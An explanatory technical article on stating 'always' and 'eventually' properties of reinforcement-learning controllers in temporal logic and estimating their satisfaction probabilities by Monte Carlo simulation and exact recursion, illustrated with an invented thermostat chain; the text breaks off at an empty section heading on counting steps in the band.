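# Finite-Horizon Temporal-Logic Properties of Controllers Learned by Reinforcement Learning, and Checking Them by Monte Carlo Simulation

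## Learned controllers, simulated runs and what is being estimated

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control something by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number (the reward) that scores what followed, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in the long run. Training produces a controller, now usually a neural network, whose rules nobody wrote by hand. Anyone who wants to rely on the controller needs to know how it will behave over time. For example, they may want to know whether it will keep a room between 19 and 22 degrees for the next hour, or bring a cold room into that range within ten minutes. The surroundings are partly random, and sometimes the controller is too, so the answer has to be a probability.

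Temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time, removes the ambiguity from phrases such as "stays within bounds". Monte Carlo simulation then estimates the probability that such a statement holds by running a random process many times on a computer. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) explains that roboticists have turned to formal notation because learned controllers are hard to interpret and perform badly in unfamiliar settings, and because reward functions are a clumsy way to state a requirement that extends over time.

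### Decision process, policy and return

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. The survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a reward function, a probability distribution for the first state and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The transition function P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that the system moves to state s′ when the controller takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action. At each time step, the controller observes the state and picks an action, and the environment produces the next state and a reward.

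A policy is the fixed rule by which a trained controller picks its actions. π(a | s) is the probability that it picks action a in state s; a deterministic policy puts probability 1 on a single action. A neural network typically takes the observation as input and outputs one probability per action. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) describes controllers that always take the most probable action, but other controllers draw an action at random according to the network's probabilities. The same network run in these two ways gives two policies, which may keep a room within bounds with quite different probabilities, so whoever tests the controller needs to know which policy will run in practice.

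The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount on later ones:

J = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᴷr_K

With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 0.37 times as much as the same reward received now. Training searches for a policy with a high expected return, which is the average of J over all the runs the policy could produce, weighted by their probability.

### A learned thermostat

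A small invented example makes the rest concrete. A learned thermostat has the task of keeping a room's temperature inside a band, the set of values that count as within bounds. The state is the zone in which the temperature lies. C is the centre of the band and E its edge, and both count as within bounds. O is out. A further state, S, stands for a cold start, with the room too cold and therefore outside the band. In each time step the room moves from the zone on the left to a zone along the top with these probabilities:

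| From | to S | to C | to E | to O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S (cold start, outside the band) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| C (centre, in the band) | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| E (edge, in the band) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| O (out of the band) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A room at the centre cannot leave the band in one step because it has to pass through the edge first. Once it enters O, it stays there, as if a safety cut-out had tripped and not been reset.

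The table has no column for actions because the policy has already made every choice. Suppose that in zone E the policy picks a gentle correction half the time and a strong one half the time, and that the gentle one brings the room back to the centre with probability 0.7 and the strong one with probability 0.9. The chance of moving from E to C is then 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.8, the figure in the table. In general,

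P^π(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a),

where the sum runs over all actions. What remains is a Markov chain, a random process with states and transition probabilities but no decisions. *Test Where Decisions Matter* (2024), a paper on testing learned policies, puts the step in one line: applying a policy to a decision process induces a Markov chain. The induced Markov chain describes policy and environment together, so that retraining the controller changes the table, and so does moving the thermostat to a draughtier house.

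Some networks have an internal memory, and Mazouni and colleagues call the resulting agents stateful. For these agents, what happens next depends on the memory as well as the zone, so the chain's state has to include the contents of the memory. This makes the chain much larger but doesn't change the principle.

### One run, one toss

To simulate the thermostat, a computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 at every step. From C, the room stays at the centre if the number is below 0.9 and moves to the edge otherwise. From E, it returns to the centre if the number is below 0.8, stays at the edge if the number is from 0.8 up to 0.99, and moves to O if the number is higher. A run that starts in C with the draws 0.42, 0.95 and 0.31 therefore goes C, C, E, C. Its probability is the product of the three transition probabilities, 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.072. The run C, C, E, O has probability 0.9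 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0009.

The horizon is the fixed number of steps over which a property is evaluated. The always property holds if the temperature is in the band at every step of the horizon, and the eventually property holds if it is in the band at one or more steps. Over three steps, the run C, C, E, C satisfies the always property and the run C, C, E, O violates it. Every run either satisfies a property, scoring 1, or violates it, scoring 0, so each run amounts to a toss of a biased coin. The coin's bias is the satisfaction probability p, the probability that a random run satisfies the property. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) treats runs as Bernoulli trials, the statistical term for such tosses.

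With n runs and scores X₁ to Xₙ, the Monte Carlo estimate of p is the share of runs that pass:

p̂ = (X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ) / n

If 940 runs out of 1,000 pass, the estimate is 0.94. For the runs to count as independent tosses of the same coin, each must start afresh with new random numbers, and the policy must stay fixed throughout. The steps within a run need not be independent, because the whole run counts as one toss. In the thermostat example they are dependent, since a room can leave the allowed range in one step from the edge but not from the centre. A hundred runs of a thousand steps each therefore count as only a hundred tosses.

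The probability p is specific to the policy, the environment, the band, the horizon and the way the starting state is chosen. If the thermostat starts in S, which lies outside the band, the always property fails immediately, and the sensible question is whether the room enters the band before a deadline. p also doesn't describe the training method, because a second training session with different random numbers yields another policy with its own p.

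### Why the return does not give the probability

The average return computed during training does not determine how often a controller stays within bounds throughout a run. Two further invented thermostats illustrate this. Each receives a reward of 1 for every step in the band, over ten steps, without discounting. The first leaves the band for exactly one step in every run. The second stays in the band throughout 90% of runs and outside it throughout the other 10%. Both have an expected return of 9, but the always property holds with probability 0 for the first and 0.9 for the second.

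Let N be the number of steps that a run of n steps spends outside the band. A run fails when N is at least 1, and N is never more than n, so the failure probability is at least the average of N divided by n and at most the average of N (or 1, if that is smaller). If runs spend an average of one step in ten outside the band, this range is 0.1 to 1, and the two thermostats are at its ends. The average return determines the total time spent outside the band, but not whether that time is spread over many runs or concentrated in a few.

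Methods that add a safety constraint to training often have the same gap. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the standard constraint, under which the expected sum of costs along a run must not exceed a limit d, and states that single runs may still exceed d. Its high-probability guarantee also applies to this expected sum rather than to individual runs, and the probability is over the randomness of learning and model sampling.

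A designer could make the undiscounted expected return equal p by giving a reward of 1 at the end of each run that satisfied the property, and no other reward. Budde and colleagues make the general point that a satisfaction probability and an expected total reward are both averages over runs, the first of a 0-or-1 score and the second of a sum. But rewards in practice usually combine several aims, such as comfort and energy use, and discount later steps, so a violation near the end of the horizon lowers the return less than an early one. The returns on a training curve also come from a policy that was still changing, and often still trying random actions. Even with the 0-or-1 reward, estimating p for the finished policy would require new runs.

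Experiments support this argument, though they measure something slightly different. *Benchmarking Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning in Aquatic Navigation* (2021) compared trained models that had reached similar returns. On one safety property, the models from one random seed had a violation score of about 9.3, and those from another seed had 0. Even among the five models with the highest success rates for each algorithm, violation rates were high in some cases. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification* (2020) ran five training sessions per task and tracked a "safe rate" alongside reward and success. The safe rate started high, then moved roughly with the other curves, and diverged from them late in training, when the agents were already solving the task. In both papers the safety figure is based on the regions of the network's possible inputs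 where it picks a wrong action, not on the share of runs that go wrong. Because a network can pick wrong actions on inputs it hardly ever receives, the results are good evidence that reward and success do not establish safety, but they give little information about how often a deployed controller would leave its band.

### Calculating the probability or sampling it

Model checking systematically compares a model of a system with a property in formal notation. Its exhaustive probabilistic form works on the whole induced Markov chain. For a finite horizon, it starts with the probability of being in each state and multiplies this list by the transition table once per step, setting aside any probability that has reached a violating state. The total probability left after the last step is the probability that the always property holds, with no sampling error. *RECREG* (2026), a paper on safety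 shields for reinforcement learning, reports that the number of matrix multiplications is proportional to the horizon. The same family of methods can also work on the decision process before a policy is fixed, giving the highest and lowest probabilities that any policy in a given class could achieve.

For four zones this takes a few lines of arithmetic, so we can compare any simulation of the thermostat with exact answers. But a larger system with ten quantities, each at one of a hundred levels, has 10²⁰ states, and the table needs a row for each. Researchers call this growth in the number of states the state space explosion.

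Statistical model checking avoids the table by checking the property on randomly generated runs, and it reports the result with a bound on the statistical error. PRISM's *Statistical Model Checking*, a manual page for a widely used model checker, recommends the approach for very large models because the simulator works directly from the model's description, without building the full chain. *RECREG* can either compute the same finite-horizon probability by exact multiplication or estimate it from sampled paths. Both methods use transition probabilities that the program has estimated from data, so even the multiplication gives an exact answer only for the estimated model.

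Linear temporal logic, which can express "always" and "eventually" but not probabilities, dates from 1977. Hansson and Jonsson added probabilities in a logic called PCTL, published in 1994, with an algorithm for checking its formulas on Markov chains. Bianco and de Alfaro showed how to compute minimal and maximal probabilities for systems in which some choices are still open. These methods were exhaustive, but in 2002 Younes and Simmons's *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling* proposed using simulated runs to test whether a satisfaction probability reaches a required threshold. Their procedure can give a wrong answer, but the user sets limits on how often. It only needs to be able to generate runs of the system, so it can be used on systems too irregular for any numerical method.

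Hérault, Lassaigne and colleagues (2004), in *Approximate Probabilistic Model Checking*, estimated the probability itself, using a number of runs that the user can calculate beforehand. They compared their tool with PRISM's exhaustive method on the dining philosophers, a standard test problem in which processes compete for shared resources. The sampled answers had an error allowance of 0.01. With 3 philosophers, PRISM took 0.394 seconds and sampling took 35. With 25, the model had about 10²⁴ states, and PRISM took 2,470 seconds while sampling took 531. PRISM ran out of memory at 30 philosophers, but sampling could handle 100, in 8,364 seconds. The workstation had only 512 megabytes of memory, so the exact crossover point is now only of historical interest. Exhaustive checking is still faster and more exact on small models, and sampling is worth its error when the model is too large for memory.

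Deep statistical model checking brought neural policies into this line of work in 2020, with a driving game on a grid as the test case. At every step the simulator passes the current state to the network and carries out the action it returns. Mazouni and colleagues point out that much of the earlier work on verifying neural networks dealt with single decisions, such as classifying one image, and left out the chain of consequences that a decision sets off. Exhaustive checking is still used. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) combines a decision process, a trained policy and a PCTL formula, and reports that earlier verification methods for such policies scaled badly to networks with many layers. In the sampling approach the depth of the network hardly matters, since the simulator only has to run it. Mazouni and colleagues note that deep statistical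 model checking requires a formal, executable model of the decision problem. This requirement comes from the software, since the statistical method works with any simulator that produces independent runs.

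## Writing "always within bounds" and "eventually within bounds" as formulas

A program that scores runs needs a property it can evaluate without judgement. The sentence "The room stays between 19 and 22 degrees for the next hour" doesn't specify whether exactly 22 degrees counts or whether the hour includes the present moment. In temporal logic, the definitions of the symbols specify both.

### Always and eventually

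Let x be the temperature at a given step, and let "band" stand for the statement 19 ≤ x ≤ 22, so that both limits count as within bounds. A run satisfies the always property

G[0,T] band

if the statement is true at every step 0, 1, 2, …, T. It satisfies the eventually property

F[0,T] band

if the statement is true at one or more of these steps. G stands for "globally" and F for "finally" or "future". Some authors draw a box □ for G and a diamond ◇ for F. The interval includes both ends, so G[0,50] covers 51 readings and the 50 transitions between them. Renganathan (2026), in *Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes*, accordingly writes a six-unit temperature requirement for a chemical plant with the interval [0,5].

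Each operator can replace the other with the help of "not", written ¬:

G[0,T] band = ¬ F[0,T] ¬ band

A run is in the band at every step exactly when it is never outside it. The probability of always being in the band is therefore 1 minus the probability of being outside it at some step, so any method that computes one also gives the other. *Probabilistic Reachability and Invariance Computation of Stochastic Systems using Linear Programming* (Schmid and Lygeros, 2022) proves a matching result for systems whose policy has not yet been chosen. The highest probability of reaching a set, over all policies, is 1 minus the lowest probability of staying outside it.

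The negation of "always in the band" is "outside the band at some step", not "outside at every step", so the probabilities of G[0,T] band and F[0,T] band need not add up to 1. For example, a thermostat that starts in zone C satisfies the eventually property at step 0, so that property has probability 1 whatever happens later.

### Settling and recovering

Most real requirements combine the two operators. A cold room should reach the band soon and then remain there:

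F[0,10] G[0,50] band

The inner interval counts from whichever step the outer operator has picked. A run satisfies this formula if there is some step t, no later than step 10, such that the room is in the band at step t and at each of the 50 steps after it. This is the settle-and-stay property. Swapping the operators gives

G[0,50] F[0,10] band

which means that from every step up to step 50, the room is in the band at that step or within the ten that follow. It may leave the band as often as it likes, provided that it always comes back in time.

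A room that alternates between 21.9 and 22.1 degrees recovers after every excursion but never settles. With these particular numbers, any run that satisfies the settling formula also satisfies the recovery formula, so recovery is the weaker requirement. Without time limits, FG means that the room eventually stays in the band forever, and GF means that it keeps returning to the band forever. *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2022) calls the FG pattern stability and uses GF to specify that a robot walks between an office and a coffee room forever.

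### How long a run has to be

A nested formula needs a run longer than any one of its intervals. The required number of steps is calculated from the innermost part of the formula outward. A statement about the present reading needs 0 further steps, "not" leaves the number unchanged, and "and" and "or" need the larger of the numbers for the two parts they join. G[a,b] and F[a,b] add b to the number for the formula inside them. Renganathan proves this rule and obtains T + S steps for F[0,T] G[0,S]. The thermostat's settling formula needs 10 + 50 = 60 steps, because the room might not enter the band until step 10. The recovery formula also needs 60.

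*Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives a longer example. A delivery robot must avoid two forbidden regions during [0,3], reach a first delivery point during [1,2], and then reach a second within one time unit. Checking avoidance requires a trajectory of 3 time units, and checking the two deliveries requires 2 + 1 = 3, so checking the whole formula requires 3.

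The rule can overestimate the number of steps needed, but it never underestimates it. For example, G[0,50] (band or not band) is true of every run, so evaluating it requires no simulation, but the rule still gives 50. For this reason, *Shrinking Horizon Model Predictive Control with Signal Temporal Logic Constraints* (2017) distinguishes the true horizon of a formula, which is the smallest number of steps that always decides it, from the upper bound obtained by adding up nested intervals.

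A simulator that cuts every run off after 50 steps can't evaluate the settling formula properly. If a room enters the band at step 8 and is still there at step 50, it has stayed for 42 steps, but the formula also depends on the next 8, which weren't simulated. Counting such a run as a success inflates the estimate, and counting it as a failure deflates it. A run can safely be stopped early only when its result can no longer change. A run fails the always property at its first step outside the band and satisfies the eventually property at its first step inside.

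### Three notations and a threshold

Probabilistic computation tree logic, the PCTL of Hansson and Jonsson, puts the probability inside the formula. An example from PRISM reads

send → P≥0.95 [ true U≤10 deliver ]

and means that once someone has sent a message, the probability of its delivery within 10 steps is at least 0.95. U is the "until" operator. φ U≤10 ψ holds if ψ becomes true within 10 steps and φ is true at every step before that. With "true" on the left, nothing in particular has to hold in the meantime, and "until" reduces to "eventually". When the policy is still open, a formula has to specify which policy it is about, so Wang, Roohi and colleagues (2020), in *Statistically Model Checking PCTL Specifications on Markov Decision Processes via Reinforcement Learning*, write separate operators for the highest and the lowest probability over all policies. For a trained controller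 with a fixed policy, the two are the same number.

Bounded linear temporal logic (BLTL) has time limits on its operators but no probability operator, so each formula describes a single run. Probability is added by asking whether a random run satisfies a formula φ with probability at least θ, which *Dynamic Verification of SystemC with Statistical Model Checking* (2014) writes as Pr≥θ(φ). For example, a thermostat that stays in the band for 50 steps with probability 0.948 passes for θ = 0.9 and fails for θ = 0.95.

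The difference between PCTL and BLTL matters for nested properties. In PCTL a temporal operator can only stand directly inside a probability operator, so F≤10 G≤50 band is a BLTL formula but not a PCTL formula. The nearest PCTL formula is P≥θ [ F≤10 P≥q [ G≤50 band ] ], which requires a probability of at least θ of reaching, within ten steps, a state from which the chance of staying in the band for 50 steps is at least q. For the thermostat starting cold, the probability of reaching such a state is 0 if q is 0.95, because no state qualifies, and 0.893 if q is 0.94, because zone C qualifies. The probability that a run settles and stays is 0.846, which the PCTL formula does not give for any choice of q. Someone who wants the share of runs that settle should therefore use the BLTL formula.

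Signal temporal logic (STL) replaces labels such as "deliver" with inequalities about measured quantities, such as x ≥ 19, and allows continuous as well as discrete time. Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues used it to compare four neural-network controllers that keep a simulated car in its lane. Because STL formulas contain numbers, they allow a finer score than pass or fail.

### The margin

The margin, which the literature calls robustness, is a signed number for how far a run is from the opposite verdict. The statement x ≥ 19 has margin x − 19, and x ≤ 22 has margin 22 − x. Joining two statements by "and" takes the smaller of their margins, according to the definitions in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), so the margin of the band is the distance to the nearer limit, with a minus sign outside. "Always" then takes the minimum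 over time and "eventually" the maximum. Here is a short run that starts slightly cold:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature x | 18.4 | 19.6 | 20.5 | 21.7 | 21.2 |
| x − 19 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| 22 − x | 3.6 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Margin of the band | −0.6 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

G[0,4] band has margin −0.6, because of the cold start, and F[0,4] band has margin 1.5. For F[0,2] G[0,2] band, the three possible windows have minimum margins of −0.6, 0.3 and 0.3. The largest of these is 0.3, so the run settles with a margin of 0.3 degrees. The run would still satisfy this formula if every reading in the table were wrong by less than 0.3 degrees.

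Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues define a related quantity, the robustness degree, as the distance from a run to the nearest run that violates the formula. This distance is hard to compute in general, and the minimum-and-maximum rules are an easier approximation.

A margin of exactly 0 does not by itself show whether a statement is true. Renganathan gives the example of x ≥ 5 when x is 5. The statement is true and its negation is false, but both have margin 0. For formulas that combine only "at least" and "at most" conditions with "and", "always" and "eventually", a run satisfies the formula exactly when its margin is 0 or more. However, *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) counts a run as satisfying a formula only if the margin is above 0, whereas *Continuous-time Signal Temporal Logic Planning with Control Barrier Function* (2019) accepts 0.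 The two conventions can give noticeably different pass rates when a sensor reports tenths of a degree, because readings of exactly 22.0 will be common.

The always margin depends only on the worst reading, so a run that dips to 18.4 once has the same margin as one that stays at 18.4 for an hour. The average margin, like the average return, does not determine the satisfaction probability. If half of a controller's runs have margin 1.4 and the other half −0.1, the average is positive, at 0.65, but half the runs fail. The margin is still useful as a training reward, and one can compute statistical bounds on it from a sample of runs.

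### Between the readings

A simulator records the room's temperature only at separate steps. If the temperature leaves the band after one reading and returns before the next, the recorded run satisfies the "always" property but the real room doesn't. Sampling can therefore overstate how often "always" holds, and it can understate how often "eventually" holds because a brief visit to the band can fall between two readings. For nested formulas, the error can be in either direction.

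A limit on how fast the temperature can change also limits how far it can stray between readings. Suppose the steps in the table are one minute apart and the room can warm or cool by at most 1.2 degrees a minute. Every reading from step 1 to step 4 is in the band, so the recorded run satisfies G[1,4] band, with a margin of 0.3. But between the last two readings, 21.7 and 21.2, the temperature could have risen to 22.05, outside the band, and come down again.

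Every moment is at most half a step from a reading. If the temperature changes at a maximum rate L and the step length is Δ, the temperature at any moment is within LΔ/2 of the nearest reading, so an always margin above LΔ/2 guarantees that the room stayed in the band between readings too. With one-minute steps, LΔ/2 is 0.6 degrees, so the margin of 0.3 is too small. With readings every 20 seconds, LΔ/2 is 0.2 degrees, and the same margin is enough. This argument needs a true maximum rate, but many noise models, including the common Gaussian one, allow a jump of any size with some small probability. For those models, the designer has to choose a step short enough that excursions between readings are unlikely or don't matter.

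### Computing the probabilities backwards

For a finite Markov chain, we can compute these probabilities exactly by working backward from the end of the horizon. This gives the answer for every starting state at once, whereas carrying probabilities forward gives it for one starting state at a time.

Let Aₖ(s) be the probability that a room in zone s is in the band now and at each of the next k steps. With no steps left, only the present matters, so A₀(s) is 1 if s is in the band and 0 if it isn't. With k + 1 steps left,

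Aₖ₊₁(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · Aₖ(s′) if s is in the band, and 0 otherwise,

where the sum runs over all zones s′. Schmid and Lygeros derive the rule by giving each step a 1 if the system is in the safe set and a 0 if it isn't. The product of these numbers is 1 exactly when the run was safe throughout, and its expected value is the probability in question. They then split that expected value according to where the next transition leads. Because the chain is Markov, the values for k remaining steps are all that the calculation for k + 1 steps needs.

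The rule for "eventually" differs only in what happens inside the band. Let Rₖ(s) be the probability of being in the band at some point from now until k steps ahead. R₀ is the same as A₀, and

Rₖ₊₁(s) = 1 if s is in the band, and Σ P(s, s′) · Rₖ(s′) otherwise.

For the thermostat, zones C and E are in the band, and the always rule becomes a pair of equations:

Aₖ₊₁(C) = 0.9 · Aₖ(C) + 0.1 · Aₖ(E)

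Aₖ₊₁(E) = 0.8 · Aₖ(C) + 0.19 · Aₖ(E)

The missing 0.01 in the line for E is the chance of moving to O, from which the probability of success is 0. Starting from A₀(C) = A₀(E) = 1, repeated substitution gives:

| Steps k | From C | From E |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9881 |
| 3 | 0.9979 | 0.9869 |
| 10 | 0.9903 | 0.9794 |
| 50 | 0.9476 | 0.9372 |

A room that starts at the centre therefore stays in the band for 50 steps with probability about 0.948. Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, define a system's safety by its worst starting point in a given set. By that definition, a thermostat that may start anywhere in the band has a safety of 0.937, the figure for E.

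From the cold start S, the eventually rule is Rₖ₊₁(S) = 0.2 + 0.8 · Rₖ(S), which gives 0.2, 0.36 and 0.488 after one, two and three steps. After ten steps the value is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.893.

The settling property requires the room to enter the band within ten steps and then stay for 50. The room always enters at C and never returns once it leaves, so only its first entry counts. The probability is 0.8926 × 0.9476, or about 0.846. The recovery property G[0,50] F[0,10] has a slightly higher probability from the same start, about 0.849, because the room only has to remain in the band until step 50, rather than for 50 steps after it arrives.

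The multiplication would be wrong if the room could leave the band and come back, because a run that left after its first entry might still return and settle. The usual fix is to add memory to the chain. Here, each state would record the zone and the number of consecutive readings in the band, up to 51. A run satisfies the settling formula exactly when this count reaches 51 by step 60, which is an "eventually" property of the larger chain.

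Voloshin and colleagues do the same for arbitrary formulas of linear temporal logic by pairing the decision process with an automaton, a machine that tracks how much of the formula a run has fulfilled. Wang and colleagues point out that, for a general formula, the effort of building the automaton can grow double-exponentially with the formula's length. Simulation doesn't need an automaton, since a program can check the recorded temperatures directly.

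Continuous states are a harder obstacle for the exact method. Laurenti and Lahijanian use the same recursion, written for the probability of failure, but on a continuous range of temperatures the recursion would need a value for each of infinitely many states. Exact answers then generally can't be computed, so numerical methods have to use approximations and bounds.

### One step and the whole horizon

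A controller that is in the band 99.9% of the time can still be likely to leave it at least once during a long run. If each step independently has a probability of 0.999 of being in the band, the probability that 1,000 steps in a row are all in the band is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. To stay in the band for all 1,000 steps with probability 0.99, the controller would need a failure probability of about 1 in 100,000 per step.

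Steps of a real controller are seldom independent, since a room near the edge now is likely to be near it a moment later. The union bound works without independence. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so

P(outside the band at some step) ≤ P(outside at step 0) + … + P(outside at step T).

If the failure probability is 1 in 100,000 at each of 1,000 steps, the probability of success over the whole horizon is therefore at least 0.99, however the steps depend on one another. If it is 1 in 1,000 at each step, the sum reaches 1, and the bound shows only that the success probability is at least 0. The per-step probabilities alone cannot give a better bound, because every run might leave the band for exactly one step, as the earlier thermostat's runs did.

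The bound can also be useless when the true risk is small. In the thermostat, a room that has left the band stays out, so the sum counts an early failure again at every later step. From C, the probabilities of being outside at steps 1 to 50 add up to about 1.32, although the probability of ever leaving is 0.052.

Counting only the first exit avoids the repetition. After the first few steps, a room that is still in the band is at the edge about 11% of the time, and from there it leaves with probability 0.01. The risk is therefore about 0.0011 per step, or 0.055 over 50 steps, which is close to the exact figure. For each step, a tester needs the probability that the room leaves the band given that it has stayed in it so far, not the share of time it spends outside. Multiplying the corresponding conditional probabilities of staying gives the exact probability of staying in the band over the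 whole horizon, whether or not the steps are independent.

### Why the horizon is finite

Because the thermostat has a chance of about 0.0011 of leaving the band at each step, its probability of staying in the band is 0.948 for 50 steps, 0.577 for 500 and 0.333 for 1,000. With no time limit, the probability is 0. It would also be 0 for a far better thermostat that left the band once in a million years, so an "always" property with no time limit can't be used to tell the two apart. According to Laurenti and Lahijanian, in general either the safe set contains a region that the system can never leave, or the probability of staying safe forever is 0, as it is for a system with Gaussian noise at every step. An "eventually" property also needs a time limit. The cold room reaches the band with probability 0.893 within 10 steps and 0.988 within 20, but with no deadline the probability is 1, and it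 would still be 1 for a heater that took weeks.

Simulation is another reason to set a time limit. A run of 50 steps is enough to determine whether that run satisfies G[0,50] band, but no finite run can confirm that a room stays in the band forever. Daca, Henzinger and colleagues (2015) note in *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* that a tester can get statistical guarantees for bounded properties just by watching runs, but needs some information about the chain for unbounded ones.

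Their example is a chain in which some runs reach a goal and others end up moving back and forth between two states. If there is no exit from that pair, the probability of reaching the goal is 0.5. If there is an exit to the goal, however improbable, every run that enters the pair eventually takes it, and the probability is 1. A tester who has never seen the exit can't tell which is true. Voloshin and colleagues go further, saying that even infinite data from a simulator is not enough to verify a formula without time limits unless one knows a lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities.

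A time limit makes the problem harmless, as the thermostat example shows. Suppose a tester has never seen the room leave the band from the edge, and the true probability of this is either zero or one in a billion. Without a time limit, the "always" property has probability 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. Over 50 steps, it has probability 1 in the first case and at least 0.99999995 in the second, so the tester doesn't need to know which case is true.

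A tester who knows the smallest possible transition probability can handle the unlimited case. Suppose every transition that exists has probability at least 0.01, as in the thermostat's table. If a room has an exit at its edge, the probability that a run visits that edge 500 times without leaving is at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007. After 500 such visits, the tester can be fairly confident that there is no exit. Daca and colleagues regard knowing the smallest probability as a light assumption in many settings, since chemists often know bounds on reaction rates, and anyone with a PRISM model can read the probability from its text. The assumption is much harder to justify for a neural network that controls a physical process, because temperatures vary continuously, the network may respond differently to each of them, and there is usually no smallest probability.

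## Turning the properties into rewards for training

A designer who wants a controller to satisfy G[0,50] band has to turn the formula into a reward, because the training algorithm works only with rewards. The first section mentioned an exact translation: a run earns 1 at its last step if it satisfied the formula and nothing otherwise, with no discount. The expected return is then

E[J] = 1 · p + 0 · (1 − p) = p.

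Maximising the return therefore maximises the satisfaction probability, and a policy with a higher return is always more likely to satisfy the formula. But learning from such a reward can take a very large number of runs, so most methods use rewards that arrive more often, and these can give a higher return to a policy that is less likely to satisfy the formula.

### What the policy needs to observe

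For every state s and action a, Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, it moves this estimate a little towards the reward just received plus the highest Q value in the next state. With the exact reward, Q(s, a) estimates a satisfaction probability, but only if the state contains everything the probability depends on, which is more than the temperature.

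One missing item is the time left. Suppose a cold room has two kinds of heating. Normal heating brings it into the band with probability 0.2 at each step. A boost spends one step warming up, while the room stays cold, and succeeds with probability 0.5 at the next step. With two steps left, the boost reaches the band with probability 0.5 and normal heating with probability 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. With one step left, the boost can't finish in time, but normal heating still succeeds with probability 0.2. A policy that observes only "cold" can't make the right choice in both cases. *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Aksaray, Jones and colleagues, 2016) gives a similar example of an agent that must reach a region before a deadline. With one step left, the agent should get as close as it can, but early in the run the optimal policy may lead it further away.

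The state also lacks information about the past. A vehicle that must visit region A before region B should head for B only if it has already been to A. The end-of-run reward also depends on the past, since a room that is in the band at step 50 may have been outside it earlier. The solution is to give the state three parts: the zone, the number of steps left, and a small memory that a program updates at every reading.

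| Property | Memory | Update at each reading | The run earns 1 if |
|---|---|---|---|
| G[0,50] band | a flag, initially 1 | 0 from the first reading outside the band | the flag is 1 |
| F[0,50] band | a flag, initially 0 | 1 from the first reading inside the band | the flag is 1 |
| F[0,10] G[0,50] band (settling) | a count of consecutive readings inside, initially 0 | plus 1 inside, back to 0 outside, fixed once it reaches 51 | the count is 51 |
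| G[0,50] F[0,10] band (recovery) | a count of consecutive readings outside, initially 0 | plus 1 outside, back to 0 inside, fixed once it reaches 11 | the count is below 11 |

Settling requires 60 steps, so its enlarged state has at most 4 zones × 61 times × 52 counts = 12,688 possible values. Storing the last 51 zones instead would give 4⁵¹ possible values, or about 5 × 10³⁰. Aksaray and colleagues stored a window of recent states, so they could use only short windows. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives* (Venkataraman, Aksaray and Seiler, 2020) replaced the window with counters like those in the table. On a task of patrolling two regions of a grid, with a window of five readings, training took 18 minutes with counters and 290 minutes with the stored window. With six readings, the stored window exceeded the software's limit on array size. On a small settling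 task, the policy trained with counters satisfied the formula in 498 of 500 test runs. On the patrolling task, it did so in 68% of test runs when the agent had to visit both regions within every two steps, and in 84% when it had five steps.

In *TGPO*, Meng, Chen and Fan (2025) measured how much the extra information helps by varying what the policy observed while keeping the reward the same. They used ten signal temporal logic tasks for a simulated point moving in a plane. The success rate was 84.6% when the policy observed the time and its progress through the task, 47.5% when it observed only the time, and 11.4% when it observed neither. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) replaces the automaton state with a representation that a network learns, and proves that the two are equivalent if the representation predicts accurately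 enough.

A policy trained on the enlarged state needs the clock and the memory after training too. Whoever tests it has to supply both.

### Why the exact reward is hard to learn from

Suppose an untrained thermostat leaves the band with probability 0.1 at each step. It stays in the band for 50 steps in about 1 run in 200, and for 100 steps in about 1 run in 38,000. Until the first success, every run receives a reward of 0, whether it fails at step 1 or step 99, so the algorithm has no evidence that any action is better than another. When a run does succeed, its single reward doesn't show which of the 100 actions mattered.

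Researchers call such a reward sparse, and *Actor-Predictor Architecture* says that sparsity makes learning from formal specifications challenging. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) measured the effect on a task with three subtasks to complete in order. With extra rewards for progress, training converged in 75 episodes (training runs). Without them, the paper's satisfaction measure averaged 5.67% after the same number of episodes. It eventually reached a similar maximum, so in this case the sparse reward slowed training but did not lead to a worse policy. For a longer task, or one where each run is expensive, the extra training may be impractical.

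### Counting steps in the band

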